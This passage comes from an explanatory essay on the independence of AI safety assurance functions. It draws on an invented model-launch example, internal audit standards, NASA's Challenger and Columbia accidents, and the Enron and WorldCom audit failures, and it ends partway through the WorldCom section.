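# Independence of AI assurance functions: reporting lines, escalation routes and what happens to findings

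## What independence means and how a finding reaches a launch decision

An assurance function is the people inside or alongside a company who check whether a product or its safeguards are safe enough and report what they find. At an AI company, it usually includes the staff who test a new model for dangerous abilities, the managers or committees who review the results, and sometimes outside evaluators. It is independent to the extent that the people who want to release the model don't control the work, pay and careers of the people who check it. Engineers, auditors and bank risk officers faced this problem long before AI companies did, and most of the vocabulary comes from auditing.

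Many AI developers now publish safety frameworks, policies that specify the safeguards required for different model capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Someone has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and the answer can delay a launch by weeks. The launch executive, who is accountable for releasing the product on time, therefore has an interest in that judgement.

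A finding is a documented result or judgement that could change, delay or stop a launch. Auditors use the word more narrowly, for a gap between a set criterion and the actual situation. In AI testing, the criterion is often open to dispute because, as Stelling and colleagues observe, many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

Research suggests that inconvenient findings are at a disadvantage in technology companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 papers, more than 120 of which mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Much of this literature relies on interviews, and a good deal of it concerns fairness, privacy and transparency. It supports a general claim about priorities but provides little evidence of how often companies suppress specific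 safety results.

### One finding on its way up

In this invented example, a company plans to release a model on 30 June. On 9 June a tester finds that the model gives usable help with a cyberattack in 18 of 100 attempts when the user spreads the request over several messages. The company's safety framework requires safeguards that "reliably" block such requests, and the safety team has always taken "reliably" to mean a failure rate below 5%.

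Before a finding reaches the board, someone can weaken it by softening its wording, narrowing its scope, reclassifying it below a threshold, delaying it past the launch date, or leaving it out of the summary. There can be honest reasons for each of these, so a director who reads only the final paper will often be unable to tell whether someone meant to hide the finding.

Testers can soften a finding without being asked, for example by changing "the safeguards failed in 18% of attempts" to "refusals were less consistent in some longer conversations". *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) describes industry researchers who were reluctant or unwilling to discuss possible harms because their companies stressed the positive side of innovation. A tester at such a company may also decide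 that a result is too preliminary to write up.

The tester tried one technique thoroughly and two related ones only briefly, so the team lead cuts the two from the draft and retitles it as a study of a single technique. This is scientifically defensible, but it makes a general weakness in the safeguards look like an isolated flaw that a filter might fix. The lead then asks for a repeat of the test, which is also good practice but takes until 19 June.

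The head of safety has to determine which side of the threshold the result falls on. The model also failed 12 of 1,000 tests in which the whole request came in one message. Pooling the two sets gives a failure rate of 30 in 1,100, or 2.7%, which is well below the limit. The finding then no longer triggers the framework, even though nobody has falsified anything. The pooled figure may describe ordinary use fairly well, but an attacker will use the technique that works, for which the failure rate is still 18%.

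The head of safety also has to persuade. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. These staff had little authority over products and had to negotiate with the teams that controlled them. It helped to argue that a regulator would care or that the problem was a defect in product quality. Concerns that fitted neither argument were harder to get addressed. So assurance staff do some of the narrowing themselves, as they learn which version of a problem gets a hearing.

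The launch executive can put off acting on the finding without disputing it, either by accepting it in full and scheduling the repair for the July update or by asking for one more analysis, due on 5 July. Either way, the finding stays accurate but comes too late to change the decision. One researcher interviewed for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* complained that product teams "won't wait for our publications". That remark concerned papers awaiting peer review, which is much slower than a safety test, but the same scheduling problem applies to safety tests on a smaller scale.

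Finally, the chief executive's office writes the board paper, which gives the launch a page and safety one line: "Pre-release testing complete; remaining issues tracked." Directors need a summary because they cannot read every test log, but this one omits the 18% figure. Unlike a reworded sentence, an omission leaves no trace in the document, so a director who has never seen the figure has no reason to ask about it.

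The tester might object at any of these steps. An escalation route is a recognised way to take a disputed finding past one's manager. Without one, a tester who disagrees with the team lead can either accept the edit or take the finding to someone more senior at personal risk.

### Position, state of mind and the parts of independence

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the professional body for internal auditors, the company staff who check governance and controls on behalf of the board. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the function's ability to do its work without bias. Independence in this sense depends on the function's place in the organisation, whereas objectivity, "an unbiased mental attitude", is a quality of the individual auditor.

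An independent position and an independent state of mind do not always go together. A tester who reports to the launch executive may be honest, and a head of safety whom only the board can dismiss may still hold shares in the company and badly want the model to succeed. Outsiders can check position against charters, organisation charts and minutes, but they have no good way to inspect anyone's state of mind. The table lists the parts of position, each with the rule that the IIA applies to internal auditors. These rules do not generally apply to AI safety teams and are used here only as a benchmark.

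| Part | What to check | The IIA's rule for internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who can hire and dismiss the head? | The board authorises both; senior management gives its views |
| Pay and budget | Who sets the head's pay, and who can cut staff or resources? | The board approves the budget but only gives input on pay |
| Access to evidence | Can the function get at data, records and people without the launch team's permission? | Unrestricted access to whatever the mandate requires |
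| Wording of the report | Who can change the text before it goes up? | Freedom from interference in communicating results |
| Route to the board | Can the head speak to directors with no executive in the room? | Yes, at least once a year; quarterly is leading practice |
| Stop authority | Can the function block a launch? | No; internal audit does not take on management's decisions |

Independence is weakest on pay. Even in internal audit, where practitioners have thought hardest about independence, management runs the process for evaluating and paying the function's head, the chief audit executive, and directors contribute to it. The IIA also lists situations that may impair independence, and several closely match the invented example: management pressing auditors to suppress or change findings, limiting the scope of agreed work, restricting access to records or staff, and cutting the budget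 until the function cannot do its job.

A company can grant some parts of independence and withhold others. A standing invitation to board meetings does little for a head of safety if the launch executive controls the computing power for tests, or if the safety team sees only an early version of the model and the company releases a later one.

### Whom the function answers to

A function's reporting lines show whom it answers to. The functional line runs to whoever sets its work and appoints and removes its head, and the administrative line runs to whoever manages its budget and daily affairs. The IIA wants the chief audit executive to report functionally to the board. As leading practice, it also wants the role to report administratively to the chief executive, because a senior position gives the auditor standing to challenge other managers.

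The IIA's guidance also advises against having a chief audit executive report to the chief financial officer while auditing the treasury, which answers to the same officer. The AI counterpart would be a head of safety who reports to the executive in charge of launches. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that its safety team "reports to the board" unless they also know whether the board can dismiss the team's head or only receives a quarterly presentation from them.

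These relationships are part of the wider three lines model. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) dates the model to the late 1990s or early 2000s and says it spread rapidly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The IIA issued its current version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* (2026). The first line is management, which owns the risks and runs the processes that control them. The second is specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance.

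In an AI company, the research and product teams are the first line. The safety team that evaluates their models belongs mostly to the second, but if it also builds the safeguards, it is doing some first-line work and partly evaluating itself. Norman Marks complains in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that the 2026 wording makes the second line so broad that functions such as information security fit in both lines, and his complaint applies fairly strongly to AI safety teams.

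The second line is part of management. Its ordinary reporting chain ends with an executive, so its findings reach directors only if the company adds another route. Schuett recommends that AI companies add one by having the chief risk officer, the executive who leads risk oversight, report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes the technical sense of "internal audit", a function that is separate from senior management and reports to the board, from the loose sense, any check that a company carries out on itself. The term can mislead because a company can truthfully announce an internal audit of its model without having a third line. Both that paper and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) propose ways to give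 AI developers an internal audit function in the technical sense.

How well the model works is uncertain. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisations followed it. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also reports a criticism that applies to the invented example, that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. The Chartered IIA, the British professional body, writes in *The three lines of defence* that the model is no "silver bullet", since much depends on an audit function's standing and resources, but that a badly positioned function can lose its ability to help the board challenge management.

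### Advice and stop authority

Most assurance functions can advise against a launch but lack stop authority, the power to block it. For internal auditors, this limit is deliberate. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that they may offer advice as long as they take on no management responsibility or decision-making authority. An auditor who had approved a launch could hardly give the board an independent opinion on that decision.

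The argument for giving an assurance function a veto is that an executive can override advice without saying so, whereas a veto forces the disagreement into the open. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) describes a practitioners' workshop where several groups wanted to ask whether a system was appropriate at all before discussing how to repair it. The paper discusses this as the importance of being able to veto a system. However, a veto shifts the pressure from the launch executive to the head of safety, who may respond by classifying fewer results as serious. Companies can also divide the roles, as OpenAI does with an advisory group that recommends safeguards and a board committee that can halt a release.

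Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve companies' published frameworks seldom make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Most use phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. These scores cover only published documents as they stood in 2025, so they do not account for unpublished internal rules or show whether companies follow the published ones.

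### Two invented calculations

Both of the following illustrations are invented, and their numbers describe no real company. The first concerns the person who decides. Suppose that a decision-maker halts a launch when

p × H × s > c

where p is the chance of harm, H the cost of that harm, s the share of the cost that the decision-maker bears, and c the cost of delay. Let p be 0.02, H $1 billion and c $15 million. Someone who bears the whole cost compares an expected loss of $20 million with $15 million and halts. Someone who bears half compares $10 million with $15 million and launches. They have the same evidence and agree on every fact.

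The decision changes at a share of 75%. A person who bears the full loss halts once the chance of harm passes 1.5%, while a person who bears half halts only once it passes 3%. Softening the wording of a finding can also change the decision. If two rounds of softening lower the estimate from 2% to 1.4%, the expected loss is $14 million and even the person who bears the full loss goes ahead.

The formula simplifies by assuming that a halt removes the danger entirely and that the decision-maker knows p, bears the whole cost of delay and cares only about money. It also doesn't show that passing the decision upwards will help. When the harm falls on the public, directors also bear only part of it, so moving the decision to the board changes the result only if they bear a larger share than the original decision-maker or take other people's losses into account.

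In the example, the finding passed through four layers of management: the team lead, the head of safety, the launch executive and the chief executive. If each passes it on unchanged with probability 0.8, it reaches the board intact with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the head of safety can report directly to the board, only the first two layers remain and the probability rises to 0.8², or 64%. Keeping the longer route open as well doesn't raise it further, because both routes go through the team lead and the head of safety.

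The assumption that the layers act independently is doubtful. Four managers with the same launch bonus may all alter the same findings and pass on the same others, in which case removing two of them achieves little. The 0.8 figure is also unlikely to hold for every finding, since managers may pass on an alarming one faster than a dull one, or resist it more. Even a finding that reaches the board unaltered can have no effect.

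Both calculations assume the finding is correct. A false alarm that reaches the board unchanged can cost the company $15 million for nothing, and the second calculation counts a team lead who catches the mistake as a failure.

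## NASA: the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA, the American space agency, lost two space shuttles in flight, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard. Both times, while there was still time to act, engineers had doubts about the part that failed, but the doubts either did not reach the officials in charge or did not persuade them. Two public inquiries took testimony and published internal charts, logs and e-mails, so a reader can follow each finding almost hour by hour. The cases are unrepresentative, because warnings that managers were right to overrule do not lead to inquiries.

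### The eve of the Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986. Its two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint had to hold back hot gas. One joint in the right-hand booster leaked. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, reconstructed the day before the launch.

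Launch approval passed up through four levels. Contractors certified their hardware at Level IV, and project managers at Marshall and other centres reviewed it at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, was at Level II. Jesse Moore, at headquarters, was at Level I and had the role closest to that of a launch executive.

The forecast on the afternoon of 27 January was for an overnight low of 22°F (−6°C) and about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. The O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest previous launch. Thiokol's engineers met and grew alarmed. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked that its vice president of engineering take charge of the recommendation, because he wanted an engineering decision rather than a management one.

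In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood of Marshall thought Thiokol was advising delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed study. Lovingood suggested bringing Marshall's director, William Lucas, into the next call and alerting Aldrich. Reinartz told Lucas about the concern but did not pass on the suggestion, and he later testified that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

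The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol argued that cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly, so an O-ring might not fill the gap that opens in the joint at ignition. The best flight evidence came from the launch at 53°F a year earlier, when hot gas had blown past the first O-ring in two joints and left jet-black grease behind it, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Someone objected that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had examined the hardware from both flights, replied that the damage at 53°F was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

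Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, answered that none of this changed the existing case for flying. He argued that the second O-ring would hold if the first sealed late, and that two tests suggested an O-ring would work at 30°F. He also objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and later accepted that he might have said such a limit could delay the flight until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which came close to giving Thiokol stop authority.

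A Thiokol vice president, Joe Kilminster, asked for five minutes off the call, and the caucus lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive there, said a management decision was necessary. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their sketches and photographs again and gave up when nobody responded. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers.

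Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Normally Thiokol had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready. That night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, pointed out that any proof that all the joints would fail would have been wrong, because five held the next day.

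At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a new recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The Marshall managers had not heard the caucus, so they could take the silence for agreement. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing for delay, and the managers there told him that the decision was not his concern and they would pass on his points as advice.

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich shortly afterwards about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that the question belonged to Level III and that Level III had resolved it. Lucas heard at about 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and withdrawn it. He told neither Aldrich nor Moore because he believed that the "reporting chain" did not require it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and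 the head of the launch site all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. McDonald alerted the commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center.

Two other warnings were lost or weakened on the morning of the launch. An inspection crew measured surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the base of the right one, but did not report them because no launch rule mentioned surface temperature. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. The president of its shuttle division told his staff to make sure NASA knew that the company thought it unsafe to launch. At the meeting, however, Rockwell said that it "cannot assure that it is safe to fly", which NASA's managers did not interpret as opposition to the launch. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for demanding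 proof that launching was unsafe.

### The temperature record

Thiokol had better evidence than it presented. The discussion on 27 January covered only the flights with damaged O-rings, whose temperatures ran from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 launches with O-rings at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

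If temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights out of 24 would include the four coldest is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033

or about one in 300. This overstates the case a little, because it draws the line between cold and warm after looking at the data. Even so, a table of 24 rows would have given Boisjoly the numbers he lacked.

Temperature had also dropped out of the record a year earlier. On 8 February 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that cold made gas more likely to blow past the O-rings. By the Level I review thirteen days later, the detailed analysis and the mention of cold had been dropped, leaving only a single reference that called the erosion acceptable. The 18% figure disappears from the board paper in the invented example in much the same way.

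### The safety staff

NASA's safety, reliability and quality assurance staff had a standard duty to spot such trends. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission was surprised to realise that no witness had mentioned these staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference, and none of them was on the team that ran the countdown.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA's safety staff lacked independent reporting lines. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the launch site, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for getting the shuttle ready. The chief engineer at headquarters had overall responsibility for safety, but among his staff of 20, one person spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality and another spent a tenth. Marshall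 had also cut its safety workforce while the number of flights rose.

The escalation route had also weakened, partly because of the safety staff themselves. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center, where Aldrich had his office, proposed a change that ended most reporting of Level III problems to Level II. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

In July 1985, after an O-ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal at all, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on later flights until someone resolved or explained the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. Marshall did not tell Level II about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although the repair was far from finished. When the commission asked the engineer Brian Russell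 why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that the request came from James Kingsbury, the director of science and engineering, to whom Marshall's quality office reported. Kingsbury had written only a few months earlier that the O-rings needed priority attention, which suggests that he was not simply trying to hide the problem. Staff marked the problem closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy called a mistake. The quality representative therefore did not raise it at the readiness review.

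The commission found that NASA had placed safety offices under the organisations they were supposed to check. It recommended a headquarters safety office that would report to NASA's administrator and have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

NASA created the office but, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), did not give it direct authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

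Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the leading edge of the left wing, making a hole. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, superheated air entered through the hole and the wing failed. NASA had seen the strike on launch film by the second day and had two weeks to find out how bad the damage was.

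A group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team estimated the damage with a computer model, Crater, that NASA had validated for fragments of up to 3 cubic inches. They estimated the size of this foam fragment at about 1,200 cubic inches. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers had reasons to think its predictions were too high. To be sure, they needed to know exactly where the foam had hit, which meant asking the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

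| Date | Request | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, for the group reviewing launch film, asks the manager Wayne Hale for images | Hale telephones a military representative on 22 January |
| 19 January | Rodney Rocha, the debris team's co-chair, asks an engineering manager whether the crew will inspect the wing | No reply |
| 21 January | Bob White, a contractor's manager, asks the NASA manager Lambert Austin how to get images | Austin telephones the military the same day |
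| 21 January | Rocha e-mails the engineering manager Paul Shack on behalf of the whole debris team | Shuttle managers regard it as an engineering wish and not an operational need |

Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the calls he and Hale had made. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. None did, and she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. At 8:30 a.m. on 22 January, NASA withdrew the request, within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers took this as a final refusal.

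Ham decided against seeking photographs because she believed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing, and because turning the shuttle for a photograph would have interrupted its experiments. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's images were. The board later judged that a rescue by a second shuttle would have been difficult but possible.

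Ham also had a conflict of interest. She was due to help manage the next launch, about a month away, and NASA's rules would have delayed it if the foam counted as a serious unresolved problem. In an e-mail on 21 January, she called the existing justification for flying with foam losses "lousy", but the board concluded that her attention had already moved from Columbia to later flights.

On 22 January a manager in the headquarters safety office called two safety officials about the possible request for images. One replied that he had heard the strike was "in-family", meaning within previous experience. The other, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. O'Connor held the kind of post that the Rogers Commission had asked for, with a reporting line to the top of the agency, and he heard about the possible request in time to act. This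 is perhaps the clearest evidence in the two reports that a good reporting line can exist and still make no difference.

### Money, standing and the technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the safety system's weakness partly on budget cuts, which had left the system short of people, independence and authority. The shuttle programme also paid for much of the safety work on the shuttle. Safety staff who lacked the means to do their own analyses had to rely on the programme's, and were badly placed to win arguments with better-informed engineers. The board found that NASA's managers were wrong to assure it that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. It also found that safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without analysis to justify doing so.

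The Columbia board's remedy went further than the 1986 commission's. Its executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, called for an independent safety organisation and a technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them". Under this plan Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

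NASA set up its first version of an independent technical authority in 2005. The chief engineer at headquarters held the authority and delegated it by written warrant to named specialists around the agency. A year later, NASA administrator Michael Griffin replaced the warrants as part of a wider reorganisation. He wanted the authority to run through the field centres and their engineering departments, which had most of the expertise, rather than through a separate network of individuals.

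The revised system has three chains of technical authority, for engineering, safety and crew health. Programmes do not fund the people who hold authority over them. A programme manager still makes the decisions, but can accept a risk to human life only if the technical authorities agree and the people who will bear the risk consent. Moving the authority back to the centres had a drawback, because a centre's director also wants its projects to succeed. But it kept reviewers close to the work, which is also the main argument for putting AI safety staff inside development teams.

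### Diane Vaughan's explanation

The two inquiries, and the reforms that followed, mostly treat the accidents as failures to pass on or act on bad news. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol came to accept larger departures from the design step by step, without knowingly gambling with the crew's lives or breaking the rules to keep to the schedule. They analysed a small departure and found a reason to accept it, and the shuttle flew safely. They then judged the next, slightly larger departure against the one before. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986 the people who knew the joint best had been calling it an acceptable risk for years.

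Much of the evidence the Rogers Commission collected fits her account. The designers had expected no O-ring erosion. Once erosion appeared, NASA and Thiokol calculated how much was tolerable, and Mulloy agreed under questioning that the limits had risen with experience. At one stage the worst predicted erosion was 0.090 inches, and tests showed that the joint would still seal at 0.095. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every case of erosion so far, which suggests they were not hiding the problem, and advised that it was safe to keep flying. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flights inside the temperature range already tried.

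Her account fits the night before the launch less well. Thiokol's engineers did not regard a launch at 26°F as normal, and they objected until their managers stopped listening. The commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Both explanations can be true, since they cover different periods. Years of acceptance had set the standard that the engineers then had to argue against in a few hours.

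The Columbia Accident Investigation Board applied Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", to both accidents. Foam had struck shuttles many times without disaster, and a formal review before the previous mission had cleared the shuttle to fly after a large piece came off. Calling the strike on Columbia dangerous would have meant contradicting a decision that many of the engineers had helped to make.

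If Vaughan is right, reporting lines can carry a finding upwards only after someone has recognised it as a finding. A safety office that answers to the board but shares the engineers' view of normal wear will sincerely report that all is well. The technical authority could help by giving people outside the programme the decision on what counts as an anomaly. But these people have to learn about the hardware from the engineers who work on it, and may pick up the same assumptions.

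### Formal dissent and its record since 2003

People also had trouble getting dissenting views through NASA's hierarchy. *A Silent Safety Program* quotes the board's comparison with the US Navy's reactor programme, where leaders encourage minority opinions and, if nobody offers one, management must do the critical examination itself. By contrast, at the end of the Challenger teleconference, Reinartz asked for objections and took silence to mean there were none.

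NASA's management rules now set out a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or register a formal dissent if the issue is important enough to need a decision higher up. The two sides then write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. This goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above. In urgent cases they can present it orally and write it up later. The manager's decision is recorded, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator.

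The joint document makes it hard for an intermediate manager to soften one side's case, and the notice makes it hard to hold the dispute back. With such a notice, Aldrich would have known in January 1986 that there was a dispute. Someone must still be willing to start the process. It also covers contractors' employees only as far as their contracts provide, so it might not have protected Boisjoly.

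The new arrangements had an early trial in June 2006. O'Connor, still NASA's safety chief, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both declared themselves "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because foam might again come off the tank. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Griffin heard their objections and decided to launch, and the mission returned safely. Unlike Moore in 1986, Griffin knew what his safety chief thought when he made the decision, though the safe return doesn't prove he was right.

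The crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024 gave more mixed evidence. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station, and its propulsion system leaked helium. Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring its two astronauts home safely. NASA's engineers were not convinced that they understood the thrusters, and after weeks of argument the agency decided in August to send the capsule back empty. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, linked the decision to the loss of the two shuttles. Starliner landed without trouble in September, and the astronauts returned in another company's spacecraft in March 2025.

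By the standards of 1986 and 2003 this was a success, because doubt was enough to keep the crew off the vehicle. NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, was much harsher about the programme as a whole, finding hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and a breakdown in working culture. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, called the failures of decision-making and leadership more troubling than the hardware. NASA also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and Isaacman said that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the earlier decision not to do so. A Type A classification normally brings in investigators from outside the programme, so people with a stake in Starliner had helped to keep the finding below the threshold for an independent review for more than a year.

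## Enron, WorldCom and JPMorgan: auditors and risk officers under pressure

The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work on its own vehicles, and similar arrangements are normal in business. A company pays the outside auditors who judge its accounts, as well as the internal auditors and risk officers who monitor it. Three American scandals left a detailed record of what happened to particular findings under such arrangements: Enron, an energy trader, in 2001; WorldCom, a telephone company, in 2002; and JPMorgan Chase, a bank, in 2012. Congress, prosecutors and regulators obtained e-mails, memos and testimony in all three. Like the shuttle inquiries, their investigations covered only cases where something had gone badly wrong.

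### Enron and the specialist its auditor removed

Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million for 2000, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees might one day reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

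David Duncan was the partner in charge of the Enron audit. He and his team could take difficult accounting questions to Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised auditors across the firm. Carl Bass, a partner in Houston, worked for this group. He later testified that he had been taken off the audit of an Enron subsidiary in 1999 because the company thought he was "too rule-oriented".

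Bass's e-mails from 1999 onwards show that he objected to several of the partnerships and other entities that Enron kept off its books, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. A House committee released the e-mails in 2002. One dispute concerned a venture with the video-rental chain Blockbuster to deliver films over the internet. Enron wanted to show a $50 million gain on the deal in 2000, when the service was still in its trial stage. Bass questioned the accounting. Enron later reversed the gains it had recorded.

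The larger dispute was over four entities called the Raptors, which Enron had set up to absorb losses on its investments. When an investment fell in value, a Raptor owed Enron the difference, so Enron reported no loss. But the Raptors relied mainly on Enron's own shares to pay. By the end of 2000 both the investments and the shares were falling, and two of the four Raptors could no longer cover their debts. Enron proposed using the other two to cover the shortfall.

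Bass and a colleague, John Stewart, had concluded that the plan did not remove the need to account for each entity separately. According to Fox News, Benjamin Neuhausen of the standards group testified at Andersen's 2002 trial that Duncan's team disregarded this advice and that Duncan "pushed to excess on aggressive interpretation". Bass testified that the team later approved a different remedy, which he also opposed because he did not consider it a "substantive fix".

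In February 2002, a special committee of Enron's board, chaired by William Powers, found that without the restructuring, Enron would have had to take a charge of more than $500 million in the first quarter of 2001. Enron reported a net profit of about $425 million for that quarter.

In March 2001 Enron complained about Bass. "Client sees need to replace Carl," an Andersen executive wrote in a note quoted by Fox News. The standards group then took him off Enron matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Partner Denies Orders to Shred*, a report on his testimony at the trial, also attributes the move to pressure from Enron officials. In the same testimony Bass helped Andersen by saying he had not understood a colleague's talk on document retention as an instruction to shred Enron papers, so he does not appear to have held a grudge against the firm.

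Bass had some of the independence described earlier. He worked for a unit that served the whole firm, and nobody on Duncan's team was his manager. But his group could only advise. Duncan made the decisions, and his career depended heavily on one client. Bass's doubts also stayed inside the firm. The Powers committee found that Andersen had failed to tell Enron's audit committee, the directors who oversaw financial reporting and the auditors, about serious reservations its partners had expressed to one another. The directors might not have acted on those reservations. Andersen had told them in 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk, and they had let it continue.

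The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Texas Board Seeks Disciplinary Action Against Seven Accountants Involved in Enron Case* (2005) named Bass among seven Andersen accountants against whom the board had filed a complaint. The board eventually revoked his licence and that of another partner, Thomas Bauer, after deciding that they had violated professional standards in their Enron audits, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*. The decision astonished several experts. One former accounting professor told the agency that Bass deserved a medal, and Wayne Shaw, a professor of corporate governance quoted by CBS News, thought it unusual to revoke a licence over a flawed audit unless the accountant had been complicit or had shown total disregard for the rules. The board's decision doesn't alter the evidence that a client's complaint got Bass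 removed, but it suggests that an accountant whose objections are overruled may still be held responsible for the accounts.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing an investigation by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

### WorldCom and the audit that did not wait

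Andersen also audited WorldCom, where the fraud was much simpler. WorldCom paid other companies to carry part of its telephone and data traffic. Accounting rules required it to treat these payments, called line costs, as expenses, which reduce profit at once, because it got nothing lasting in return. Instead, its finance staff moved some of them into the capital accounts, as though the company had bought equipment. A business spreads the cost of equipment over the years it will be in use, so wrongly treating $100 million of expenses as an asset that will last ten years cuts first-year costs by about $90 million.

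The transfers came to $3.055 billion for 2001 and $797 million for the first quarter of 2002, according to the company's announcement, printed in The Irish Times as *WorldCom announces intention to restate 2001 and first quarter 2002 financial statements*. Without them, earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation would have been $6.339 billion for 2001 and $1.368 billion for the quarter. The false entries made up about 33% of the reported earnings on this measure for 2001 and 37% for the quarter. WorldCom would have reported a net loss in both periods.

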